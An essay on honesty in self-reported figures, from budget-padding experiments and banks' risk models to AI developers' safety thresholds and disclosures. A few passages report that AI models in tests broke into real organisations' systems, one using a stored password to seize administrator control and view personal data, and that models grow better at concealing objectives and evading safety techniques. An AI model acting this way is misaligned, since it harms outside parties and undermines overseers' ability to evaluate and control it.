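Most laboratory participants keep all the slack for themselves, but a division head who wins extra staff and equipment shares the benefit with the division. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) tested the effect of sharing in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*. They put 174 undergraduates into pairs of a manager, who made the budget request, and an assistant, who had no say in it. In some pairs the manager kept all the slack. In others the two split it equally, and the researchers doubled the exchange rate so that the manager gained as much from each unit of slack as a manager who kept it all.

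Managers padded their budgets more when they shared the extra money with an assistant. Their average honesty score was 0.10, compared with 0.19 for managers who kept all of it. Whether the assistant could see the true cost made no difference.

Managers apparently used the assistant's share as an excuse to pad their budgets. When the researchers asked the 44 managers in the sharing pairs what the assistant wanted, 43 said a padded budget. Generosity does not seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, 23 managers could either split the slack equally with the assistant or keep 80 percent of it, and they kept 80 percent in 78 percent of the rounds with any slack to divide.

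In a second experiment, the researchers asked 45 assistants beforehand how far the manager should inflate the request, and showed some of the answers to the managers. Managers who learned that their assistant wanted an honest request scored 0.62, compared with 0.23 for those who learned that their assistant favoured padding and 0.25 for those who heard nothing. Each group had only 14 to 16 managers, who made one request each, but the gap is much larger than in the first experiment. This suggests that people assume their colleagues want padding, and pad less if they learn otherwise.

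### The power to refuse

Under a trust contract, headquarters approves everything. Most real superiors can say no, and that power greatly reduces padding. Schatzberg and Stevens paired 96 MBA students as producers and superiors. The producers set their own production targets and earned a bonus for each unit above the target, so they were asking for an easy target rather than for money. When the superior had to accept the target, producers set it 82 percent below their expected output in their first set of rounds and 91 percent below once they had more experience. When the superior could reject it, the figures were 38 and 40 percent.

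A rejection left both sides with $0.50 for the round, and superiors rejected about a third of the targets. Purely selfish players would have settled on 33 percent slack and low effort. The superiors allowed slightly more slack than that, and those who allowed more got more effort from their producers on average. As a result, superiors could expect to earn about $0.59 a round, although producers still chose low effort almost two-thirds of the time. Schatzberg and Stevens conclude that a company may do better if it leaves some of the slack it can see, because employees may respond to losing it all by reducing effort the company can't observe.

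Refusing requests has a cost, however, as Antle and Eppen's model predicts. In *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (2015), Douthit and Stevens report an experiment in which superiors could reject requests for project funding. Subordinates claimed between 41 and 61 percent of the available slack, depending on the conditions, and superiors rejected between 22 and 34 percent of the requests. Every project was worth at least its cost, so the rejections lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of the total profit.

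The wording of the request also mattered. Some subordinates had to state what the project cost, which they could lie about, while others offered the superior a share of the profit without making any claim that could be false. When subordinates didn't know how much the superior earned, they claimed 41 percent of the slack if they had to state a cost and 61 percent if they only made an offer. The gap was much smaller when they did know. Rankin, Schwartz and Young had earlier found that the wording made no difference when the superior could refuse, apparently because participants then saw the exchange as a negotiation. The power to refuse may therefore make people less reluctant to lie, even though it limits how much they ask for.

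*The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting* (Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill, 2026) found that a ceiling made requests more honest but left the owner with less money. Employees submitted a cost request, and in some groups a middle manager then set a ceiling and automatically rejected any request above it. With the ceiling, average honesty rose from 51 to 65 percent, but the owner's average return on the projects fell from 520 to 370 units of the experimental currency, because the owner earned nothing from rejected projects. Antle and Eppen's headquarters announces its ceiling in advance, but these employees had to guess it, and the owner could lose a profitable project if they guessed too high.

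Competition for funds lowers requests in a similar way. Suppose several managers have projects like the one in the example, and headquarters will fund only the lowest request. A manager who asks for $1,500 will almost certainly lose. Under standard auction theory, a selfish manager with a true cost of $1,200 should ask for $1,350 when there is one rival and $1,260 when there are four. Evans and colleagues' formula would give this manager scores of 0.5 and 0.8, even though the manager is willing to lie. A modest request is therefore weak evidence of honesty when managers compete for the same money.

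Nearly all of these experiments used students dealing with strangers for small sums, and the honesty scores vary so much that no single figure will apply to real companies. Batt (2025), in *Empirical Budgeting Research in Accounting Journals*, reviewed 59 studies from two decades and found significant gaps between academic research on budgeting and the problems companies face. The finding that people ask for more when nobody can refuse them and when they have an excuse is more credible than any estimate of how much more they ask for.

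### When promoters ask for too little

By contrast, people who promote large construction projects often underestimate what they will cost. In 2002, the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects, including railways, bridges, tunnels and roads. Almost nine in ten had cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28 percent. Estimates had not become more accurate over 70 years.

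Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest mistakes would include both overestimates and underestimates, and would shrink as forecasters learned from experience. They concluded that promoters deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. Once construction is under way, a government will usually pay the extra cost rather than abandon the project.

But overruns can also arise without deception. Suppose two bridges would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate one at $90 million and the other at $110 million. If the government approves only the one with the lower estimate, that bridge will go $10 million over budget, even though the estimates were right on average. Governments also add features after they approve a project, which raises its cost. The overruns are strong evidence that estimates for approved projects are too low, but weaker evidence that promoters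 lied.

People have a reason to overstate a cost when a higher figure brings them more money, and to understate it when a higher figure would be refused and someone else will cover the overrun. The same ceiling can produce both errors. If headquarters sets a ceiling of $1,300 but quietly pays for overruns, a manager whose project costs $1,050 will ask for $1,300, and so will a manager whose project costs $1,450. Headquarters would see two identical requests, one $250 too high and the other $150 too low.

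AI developers have an incentive to overstate how much electricity they need, because a higher estimate may secure them more capacity. They also have an incentive to understate how dangerous their models are, because a higher estimate of the danger may delay a release.

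## How honesty changes when a figure is hard to check

People are less likely to act on these incentives if others can easily show that their figures are false. *Verifiability* is how well an outsider can tell whether a reported figure is true and, if it is false, whether the error was honest. A figure can be hard to verify because outsiders lack access to it, because the person reporting it is also unsure of the truth, or because nobody has agreed on what it means.

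### Access, uncertainty and vagueness

Lack of access is the easiest of these problems to fix. Suppose a manager knows a project will cost $1,200, tells headquarters it will cost $1,500, and keeps the supplier's quote in a drawer. Anyone who finds the quote will know the figure is false and that the manager knew it.

Access to a manager's information helps an auditor less when the manager is uncertain too. The division head's private figure of $10 million was only a best guess, and an auditor who read every file in the division would find support for a range of figures. Suppose honest forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the division head forecasts $8 million but the division earns $10 million. An honest forecast would fall at least that far below the result about one year in six, so a single year proves little. Four such years in a row would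 be much more suspicious, because honest errors would produce them less than once in a thousand times. An outsider therefore needs a record of several forecasts and their results to expose a biased forecaster.

More data may not help when a term has no agreed definition. Suppose headquarters asks each factory for its number of serious accidents. One manager counts every injury that needed a doctor and reports 12. Another has identical records but counts only injuries that kept someone off work for a week, and reports 3. The second manager may have chosen the narrow definition to look good, or may sincerely think it is right. Headquarters can set the definition in advance, but it will struggle to prove bad faith afterwards because either motive produces the same number. An AI developer has similar freedom when it has to decide what counts as "real help" with a biological weapon.

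Uncertainty and vagueness both make bias in a report harder to prove, because an honest person could have reported the same figure. The reporter also has some control over both. For example, a manager who never pays for a roof inspection can truthfully tell headquarters that he knows of no leaks.

### When the superior has a rough idea

Most laboratory studies of verifiability give the superior some information about the true cost and test whether requests become more honest. In *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Hannan, Rankin and Towry, 2006), some owners received a signal that narrowed the range in which a project's cost could lie. The signal did not affect anyone's pay, and participants handed their requests to the owner in person, so by padding a request they risked only the owner's good opinion.

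Budget requests were more honest with a signal than without one, but less honest when the signal was precise than when it was coarse. The second result is odd if people pad less when others can see more.

Hannan and her colleagues argued that managers can be less honest under a precise signal than under a coarse one because they have to give up more money to look honest. Suppose a project costs $1,020 and the owner knows only that projects cost between $1,000 and $1,500. Without a signal, the manager can ask for $1,500 and nobody can tell that it is too much. If a coarse signal shows that the cost is below $1,250, the manager can ask for no more than that and still look honest, which means giving up $250. If a precise signal shows that the cost is below $1,100, the manager has to give up $400. Some managers will give up $250 for the owner's approval but not $400, and if they aren't going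 to look honest, they may as well ask for the full $1,500.

A signal's accuracy matters as well as its precision. The 2006 experiment's signals were only 70 percent accurate, so a manager whose request fell outside the range could still hope that the owner would blame the signal. Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2018), in *Information system precision and honesty in managerial reporting*, ran a computerised version of the experiment with coarse and precise signals, each tested at 70 and 90 percent accuracy. This time precise signals made people more honest, though the effect was weaker when accuracy was low.

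Abdel-Rahim and Stevens also re-examined the original data and traced the earlier result to an unusual pattern, in which participants whose owners had the coarse signal became exceptionally honest in the later rounds. Abdel-Rahim and colleagues later pointed out that the 2006 paper had reported two statistical tests, one showing that precision reduced honesty and the other finding no effect.

Abdel-Rahim and Stevens used a slightly different setting, so their experiment didn't settle the matter. Douthit, Majerczyk and McLuckie Thain (2024), in *Updated Theory and New Evidence on the Effect of Information System Precision*, repeated the original experiment and found that slack fell as precision rose. They still accept the general theory that people weigh money against appearing honest. Two later experiments now contradict one fragile result, so it is reasonable to believe that better information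 usually makes reports more honest. A regulator shouldn't expect as much from a check that gives detailed answers but is often wrong.

In at least one experiment, checks made some people less honest. Cardinaels (2016), in *Earnings benchmarks, information systems, and their impact on the degree of honesty*, had 186 students request money for five production runs at an imaginary company. For some of them, headquarters checked two of the five requests against a narrow range around the true cost. The checks made students more honest when their requests could not change whether the company made a profit or a loss. But when a request could turn a profit into a loss, the checks made students less honest.

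Without checks, more of the students in that last situation had reported the true cost, and some had asked for less than the project cost, at their own expense, to keep the company profitable. Cardinaels suggests that a check that catches only large exaggerations makes small ones seem acceptable. If so, a regulator that announces how much error it will tolerate may make some people less honest than they had been under their own stricter standards.

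### Reputation and conscience

People might report honestly because they want others to think well of them, or because they think padding a budget is wrong. Only the first motive should depend on who is watching. Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, tried to separate the two motives in an experiment with 52 accounting students.

The students decoded numbers into letters in three-minute rounds. Before each one they set their own target, and they earned $1.35 plus five cents for every unit they produced above it, so a target of zero paid best. They read in the instructions that the company would like targets to match their forecasts, but that they were free to choose. Stevens, who played the manager, varied how much he could see. Afterwards the students rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had cared whether the manager thought their targets were appropriate,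 and whether a target far below their forecast would have been unethical.

| What the manager could see | Slack in the last round | Concern for reputation | Ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target and past output | 36% | 4.47 | 4.94 |
| The target only | 26% | 3.88 | 4.94 |
| Neither | 60% | 2.83 | 4.56 |

Concern for reputation fell as the manager saw less, although the drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Ethical concern hardly changed. Even students whose targets nobody would see left 40 percent of the possible slack unclaimed, and within that group only the measures of ethics helped explain who padded less.

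Slack did not rise steadily with secrecy. Students whose manager saw only the target built in less slack than those whose manager saw everything, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Stevens also warns that the ratings may contain some self-justification, since a student who had just set a target of zero had a reason to say this was fine. Conscience also varied widely among students, with some in every group taking all the slack they could and others taking none. In the fully private group, more students took all they could as the rounds went on.

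These students could predict their own output easily, so they knew when a target was too low. Conscience probably restrains people less when they are unsure of the true figure. A manager who knows that a project will cost $1,200 has to lie to ask for $1,400, but one who believes the cost is somewhere between $1,000 and $1,400 can say $1,400 and still feel honest. *Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) tested this idea in four experiments that varied how uncertain or vague people's private information was while keeping the costs and benefits of misreporting the same. How far people stretched their reports depended on the range of claims their information allowed and on how justifiable the stretching seemed.

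People may also choose vagueness when it suits them. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, which reports two preregistered experiments, found that experts with a reason to persuade their audience were more likely to use words such as "probable" instead of numbers. An expert who believes the odds are 57 percent would be lying if they wrote 66 percent, but they can write "probable" without stating either figure.

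When a checker can't see the information behind a figure, people seem to worry less about their reputation but to feel mostly the same pressure from their conscience. If the figure itself is uncertain or vague, concern for reputation and conscience can both weaken. Laboratory experiments on cost-padding, where participants know the exact cost, may therefore understate how much people slant figures they have to estimate.

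### How likely detection has to be

Penalties may work on people whom conscience doesn't restrain. Suppose a false report gains the reporter *V* if nobody detects it and costs *L* if someone does, and call the chance of detection *p*. On average, the false report earns

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L*.

A reporter who cares only about money will be honest if this is zero or less, which requires

*p* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*).

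A developer could gain $50 million from an undetected false safety claim that lets it release a model on time. If detection would only bring SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the chance of detection has to be at least 50/51, or 98 percent, to remove the financial incentive to lie. If detection also drives away customers and investors, so that the developer loses $500 million in total, a chance of about 9 percent is enough. The $50 million and $500 million are illustrative, and the true figures could be very different.

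The formula applies only if detection removes the gain, for instance because the regulator stops the release. A developer that has already sold access to the model for months may keep the $50 million and pay the penalty. It then has a reason to be honest only if *p* × *L* is at least *V*.

| Cost of detection | Chance needed if the developer loses the gain | Chance needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
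| $1 million | 98% | No chance is high enough |
| $500 million | 9% | 10% |

Doubt about intent makes detection less likely to lead to a penalty. If a law excuses honest errors, the state has to discover that a claim was false and also prove that it wasn't an honest error. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the falsehood is discovered and, if it is, a 10 percent chance that the state can prove its case. The chance of a penalty is then 5 percent. The $500 million loss no longer deters the developer, and would have to rise to $950 million to do so.

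In this example, even an inspector who found every false claim would raise the effective chance to only 10 percent. Under SB 53 the state's task is a little easier, because sincerity alone is not a defence. Customers and investors can also leave without proving anything, although they too may forgive what looks like an honest mistake.

A regulator can avoid judging intent by penalising every figure that turns out to be wrong, though this will sometimes penalise honest reporters who were unlucky. Bank regulators have used a mild version of this approach for decades, which has produced an unusually good record of how banks behave when they estimate their own risks.

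### Banks that measure their own risk

Large banks trade shares, bonds and other assets on their own account. Regulators require them to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb possible losses. Riskier trading requires more capital, but regulators let banks measure the risk with their own models. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money if its model produces a low estimate of the risk.

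The figure, called *value at risk*, is an amount that the bank's trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. Regulators count how often losses exceed it. Up to four breaches in a year leave the bank's capital requirement at its basic level. Five or more raise it, and with ten or more it is a third higher.

This gives a new result every trading day, far more checking than most forecasts get, but a single year of results still can't cleanly separate honest banks from dishonest ones. If a year has 250 trading days with independent results, an honest bank with an accurate model would have five or more breaches in about 11 percent of years by chance. A bank that understated its risk so badly that losses exceeded the figure on three days in 100 would still have four or fewer breaches in about 13 percent of years.

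A bank deciding whether to understate its risk weighs a sure saving in capital now against a possible penalty later, a trade-off that *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) also describes. The saving is worth most when the bank is short of capital, because raising more is expensive then. The bank may also have recovered by the time the penalty arrives. If banks understate risk deliberately, they should do it most when their capital is low.

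Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng tested this in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), using 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, slightly fewer than the 0.63 or so that accurate models would have produced. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its breaches in the following quarter rose by 1.17, an increase of more than twice the average.

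Greater risk alone should not lead to more breaches, because an honestly built model would give a riskier bank a higher value at risk. A poor model would lead to more breaches, but Begley and his coauthors compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. The remaining innocent explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the financial crisis, so their models failed just as their capital fell. This explanation is a serious concern because the quarterly averages imply that more than three-quarters of the breaches happened between 2007 and 2009.

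Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the line between four and five breaches. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid another, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank with five already faces much of that scrutiny and extra charge, so it has less reason to avoid the next breach. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly between the fourth breach and the fifth. Yet banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it.

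The same data show that in calm years banks reported more risk than they turned out to have. They averaged only 0.09 breaches per quarter from 2002 to 2006, a seventh of what accurate models would have produced, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. Markets may have been quieter than the banks expected, or the banks may have preferred a safety margin when it cost them little. The gaming appears to rise and fall with banks' need for capital, which makes it harder for regulators to correct for than a constant bias. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and under-reporting was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress.

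Loans allow a different test, because several banks often lend to the same company together and each estimates the chance that it will default. The company's true risk is the same for all of them, so differences between their estimates must come from the banks. Honest errors would be unrelated to how much capital each bank had. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk, and that the same bank reported lower risk when it had less capital.

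An earlier version of the study, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models* (2014), estimated the difference in default probability across a loan portfolio at up to one percentage point. A difference that large could raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as 33 percent, for example from 9 to 12 percent.

Plosser and Santos found that the link with capital was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Large and risky loans require more capital, so a bank gains more by understating their risk. Opaque loans are harder for an outsider to judge, so the stronger link there is consistent with banks slanting their estimates most where they are least likely to be challenged. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained the prices of the loans less well, which suggests that those estimates contained less information about risk.

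Comparing estimates with outcomes can reveal an error without revealing a motive. Begley and colleagues cite a 2014 draft by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, published in 2022, which found that banks' internal models systematically underestimated the credit risk in their loan portfolios. A consistent shortfall is harder to excuse than a single bad forecast, but it could also arise if every bank had honestly built its model on data from good years. A shortfall that grows with a bank's need for capital is stronger evidence of a motive.

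A bank can also lower its figure without getting any single estimate wrong, because there is no one correct way to calculate value at risk. It must choose a simulation method, a holding period and how many years of past data to use. A model that uses only a few calm years will usually produce a lower figure than one that includes a crash. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, collected data on these choices by hand and found that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator, though their actual market risk was higher.

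Regulators approve the banks' models and see the breaches, yet banks still seem to have slanted their figures through choices that were each reasonably defensible. Researchers could detect the pattern because they had a large number of comparable estimates from many banks, which they could check against daily losses or against other banks' estimates for the same loan.

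## How an AI developer's position differs from a manager's

A bank that understates its trading risk can hold less capital, and a division head who negotiates a low budget target collects a bonus. AI developers face no capital charge that rises with the danger of their models, and they receive no bonus for staying under a threshold. The evidence on managers and banks applies to developers only to the extent that they have similar reasons and opportunities to slant their reports.

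| | Division head | AI developer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Knows the market and the costs | Knows the early scores, but perhaps not the real risk | Close for scores, weak for risk |
| Who writes the target | Proposes it, and headquarters can refuse | Writes it, and California doesn't have to approve it | Close |
| What is at stake | A bonus | Delay, or the cost of safeguards | Weak |
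| Repeated dealings | Similar measures every year | New models and often new tests | Partial |
| Competition | Other divisions, for money | Other developers, for customers, staff and investors | Partial |
| Who gains | Mostly the manager | Owners and staff, and many people sign off | Weak |

### Knowing the score and knowing the risk

AI developers have even more freedom to set their own standards than managers do, because California's officials can't reject a developer's safety threshold. In Schatzberg and Stevens's experiment, budget slack fell by more than half when superiors could reject a manager's target.

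Developers also know things that their readers don't, such as early scores, abandoned tests and their own staff's objections. But a developer can have evidence of a problem without knowing that the problem exists. In 2026 Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests with an outside partner and told its models that they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the test machines online, and some of the models broke into the systems of real organisations. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, dates the earliest break-ins to April. Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted it to check its own records. If Anthropic had reported in June that no such incidents had happened, it would have been making an honest mistake.

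The division head had a private forecast of $10 million to distort. A developer may have no single figure in mind for the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. In that case, it can choose from a wide range of defensible statements.

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that this problem could grow. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company's ability to measure how well the models' aims match its own "may decline as a result", according to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If that happens, more of the errors in safety reports will be honest, and a developer will find it easier to pass off a dishonest one as a mistake.

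### What follows from crossing a threshold

When a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer has to add safeguards or, in the most serious cases, stop. If the safeguards are ready and cheap, the developer loses little by admitting that the model crossed, and it had little reason to set an easy threshold in the first place. If they would delay the release by three months while a rival launches, the threshold could matter more to the company than a bonus does to any manager. The temptation to set an easy threshold or hide a crossing should therefore vary from model to model, depending on how much money and time the next safeguard would take.

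A developer can also change its threshold after seeing the score, which few companies would let a manager do with an annual budget. California requires the developer to publish a justification for the change, but no one has to approve it. A developer could therefore publish a strict threshold, receive praise for it, and loosen it when a model comes close. Anyone who looked only at how strict the original threshold was would miss this.

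The ratchet effect probably works more slowly on developers than on salespeople. Lawmakers who "trust but verify" intend to base later rules on what companies disclose, so a developer that shows it can run an expensive test may later have to run it by law, which gives it a reason to promise less. However, the same law would bind its rivals, and a large developer might welcome a rule that smaller ones would struggle to afford to follow.

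Repeated dealings can also build a reputation for accuracy, but this is harder for developers than for banks. A bank can check its risk model's forecast against a new result every trading day, while a developer releases a few major models a year and often replaces its tests as the models become too capable for them. Outsiders may therefore never have enough comparable forecasts to tell bias from bad luck.

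### Who gains and who has to agree

At an AI developer, the gain from a faster release is spread across the owners and any employees who hold shares. Publishing a slanted figure may require the cooperation of the people who run the tests, write the system card and approve the release, and any of them could object or tell the attorney general. But involving more people does not always make a report more honest. In Church and colleagues' experiments, managers padded their budget requests more when they shared the gain with an assistant, and less when they learned that the assistant wanted an honest request. The honesty of a safety report may depend more on what staff think their colleagues want than on how many of them sign it.

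Some staff also care about safety for its own sake. The State of AI, a website, describes a researcher named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and resigned in September. Coxon said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. This is one former employee's view. It weakens the comparison with managers because the staff had motives that a bonus-seeking manager lacks, but it also supports the comparison because commercial pressure still affected them.

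Developers sometimes accept delays to improve security. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). The company warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. But theft of the model would also damage Anthropic's business, so the pause is only modest evidence that the company puts safety above profit.

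Competition can push companies towards safety as well as away from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The firms pay when the chatbot gives bad advice. In the model, competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and studies investment rather than honest reporting. Still, the logic suggests that developers will focus more on failures their customers pay for than on harms to third parties.

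### Emissions targets that disappeared

Most of the budgeting experiments tested individuals. A company that sets a public target for cutting its greenhouse gas emissions is a closer comparison for a developer's published commitment. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of those from the energy it bought.

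| What happened to the target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company met it | 633 | 60.8% |
| The company missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| The company had disclosed no outcome by 2021 | 320 | 30.7% |

When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its old climate target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

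Jiang and colleagues think some companies dropped a target because they had adopted a better one. The researchers found no significant difference in emissions cuts between the companies that met their targets and those whose targets disappeared. But of the disappeared targets whose outcome they could calculate, 63 percent would have failed. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent of the companies that dropped a target did so in 2020.

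Companies that missed their targets faced few consequences. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had already admitted the miss in their own sustainability reports. On average, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change after a failure in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals on the environment. Announcing the targets years earlier had improved the companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings. Two of the three companies that made the news, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, saw their shares underperform by about 4 and 6 percent around the time of the articles. Two cases are weak evidence, but companies may suffer more for admitting a failure than for hiding one.

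These companies behaved differently from managers who build slack into a budget. A manager wants an easy target because missing it is penalised. A company that faces no penalty for missing a target can announce an ambitious one and later forget it. AI developers were in much the same position while their safety frameworks were voluntary. Now that some laws penalise them for breaking their own frameworks, easy or vague thresholds should look more attractive to them.

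Disclosure laws may not prevent targets from disappearing. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34 percent of companies' targets disappeared, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, companies in the other countries may have been freer to exaggerate their success. The countries also differ in many other ways, so the laws may not have contributed to the difference.

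An AI developer would probably find it harder to drop a pledge unnoticed. Companies with more media coverage of their emissions met more of their targets and dropped fewer, and journalists and researchers watch the few leading AI developers closely. But each developer can still choose the test that defines a dangerous ability. Most of these companies had no such option, because a tonne of carbon dioxide means the same thing at every company.

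### One score, two readers

A division head has one main reader, who wants high profit, while an AI developer writes for several readers who want different things from the same number. Suppose a new model completes 85 of 100 simulated break-ins to company networks, and its developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 80 or more. A regulator could reasonably see a tool that could help criminals and expect the safeguards before release. An investor could also reasonably see a model that could find and repair flaws in customers' networks and can probably handle other long technical jobs that companies pay for.

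Whether a developer would prefer to overstate or understate the score depends on the financial effects of each. Suppose each extra point raises the company's value by $2 million, while crossing the threshold costs $60 million in safeguards and delay. Reporting 79 instead of 85 would lower the company's value by $12 million but avoid the $60 million cost, so a developer that cared only about money and didn't fear detection would gain $48 million by understating the score. If crossing the threshold cost only $5 million, understating the score would lose the developer $7 million, and it would do better to overstate it.

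If the model really scores 60, the same developer would gain $38 million by reporting 79, because it would impress investors without having to pay for safeguards. An expensive threshold therefore gives developers a reason to report a score just below it, whether the true score is lower or higher. A cluster of scores there would be suspicious, but with only a few major models a year, it could take a long time to tell a cluster from chance.

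When OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, it risked overstating the danger. That is evidence of restraint, but it is weaker because some investors might read the higher score as good news.

Publishing a system card makes it harder for a developer to give regulators and investors different numbers, because both can read it. The developer can still describe the same score differently. At a product launch, it might call the score a leading result in cyber defence, while in the system card it might say the score reflects a risk that existing safeguards can manage. A developer can more easily give a different account in private reports to a regulator, though a regulator who compares them with the company's public statements could use any contradiction as evidence.

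Like scores, warnings about danger can both help and hurt an AI developer. Anthropic emphasises its caution when it courts business customers (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), so talking about risk can help it sell. But its IPO filing also warns that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). We therefore can't assume that AI developers always play danger down or always play it up, because customers and regulators may react differently to the same warning.

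### What investors can sue over

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before selling shares, a US company must publish a prospectus that describes the main risks to investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue the company over a materially false statement or misleading omission in the prospectus. They don't have to prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive them, which removes one of the main obstacles to punishing a false report.

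The possible cost is also far larger than the $1 million per violation that SB 53 allows for false statements about catastrophic risk. If 5 percent of Anthropic's share price had depended on a misleading statement about safety, buyers would have overpaid by about $4 billion. They might recover only part of that, but even a small part would be much more than the state's penalty.

This liability gives a company a reason to warn too much, because investors can sue over a risk it left out but seldom over one it disclosed that never materialised. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length is therefore weak evidence of candour, as are some of the most alarming sentences. A warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is compatible with both a 1 percent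 probability and the 10 to 25 percent chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given of AI destroying humanity.

Readers disagreed about which way the filing was slanted. Mills called it unusually candid. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic would sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it said little about risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is meant to cover risks to investors. For example, when the company warned that AI might advance beyond its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, it described the result as a possible harm to its business. The omission Chakravorti noted therefore reflects securities law more than it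 reflects Anthropic's honesty.

The specific facts in the filing are more informative than the general warnings, because others can check them. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model used a stored password to take administrator control of another party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight, but outsiders would need the full records to confirm this.

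The Securities and Exchange Commission has also pursued companies that exaggerated their use of AI. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers did so by hand. An investigator can fairly easily find out whether a company uses AI at all. It is much harder to show that a developer misjudged whether its model could help someone build a weapon, so these cases probably deter companies from exaggerating what their products do more than from understating the dangers.

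### Promises to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. In October it sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information, about consumer protection, privacy, and product safety and security. The FTC has not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law in this inquiry.

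Brinsa explains that the FTC can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so sincere belief is not enough. A developer that tells customers its agents run in an "isolated" environment may have made a claim that investigators can test. The investigators may not have to rely on the developer's account, since the FTC plans to ask for information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

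On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under state law, alleging that it misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The Associated Press noted that all the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August.

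No court has tested these claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight suits are not independent pieces of evidence, because the states coordinated, share the same lawyers and use long identical passages. Most of the alleged harms involve matters such as dangerous medical advice, suicide and children's data, rather than the catastrophic risks that safety thresholds cover.

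One allegation does resemble the vanished emissions targets. The states say that OpenAI broke a pledge to direct a larger share of its computing power to safety research. If a court treats that as deception, breaking a voluntary safety pledge could become expensive. Developers might then keep more of their pledges, or they might make fewer and vaguer ones, since replacing specific numbers with cautious wording can reduce most of these legal risks.

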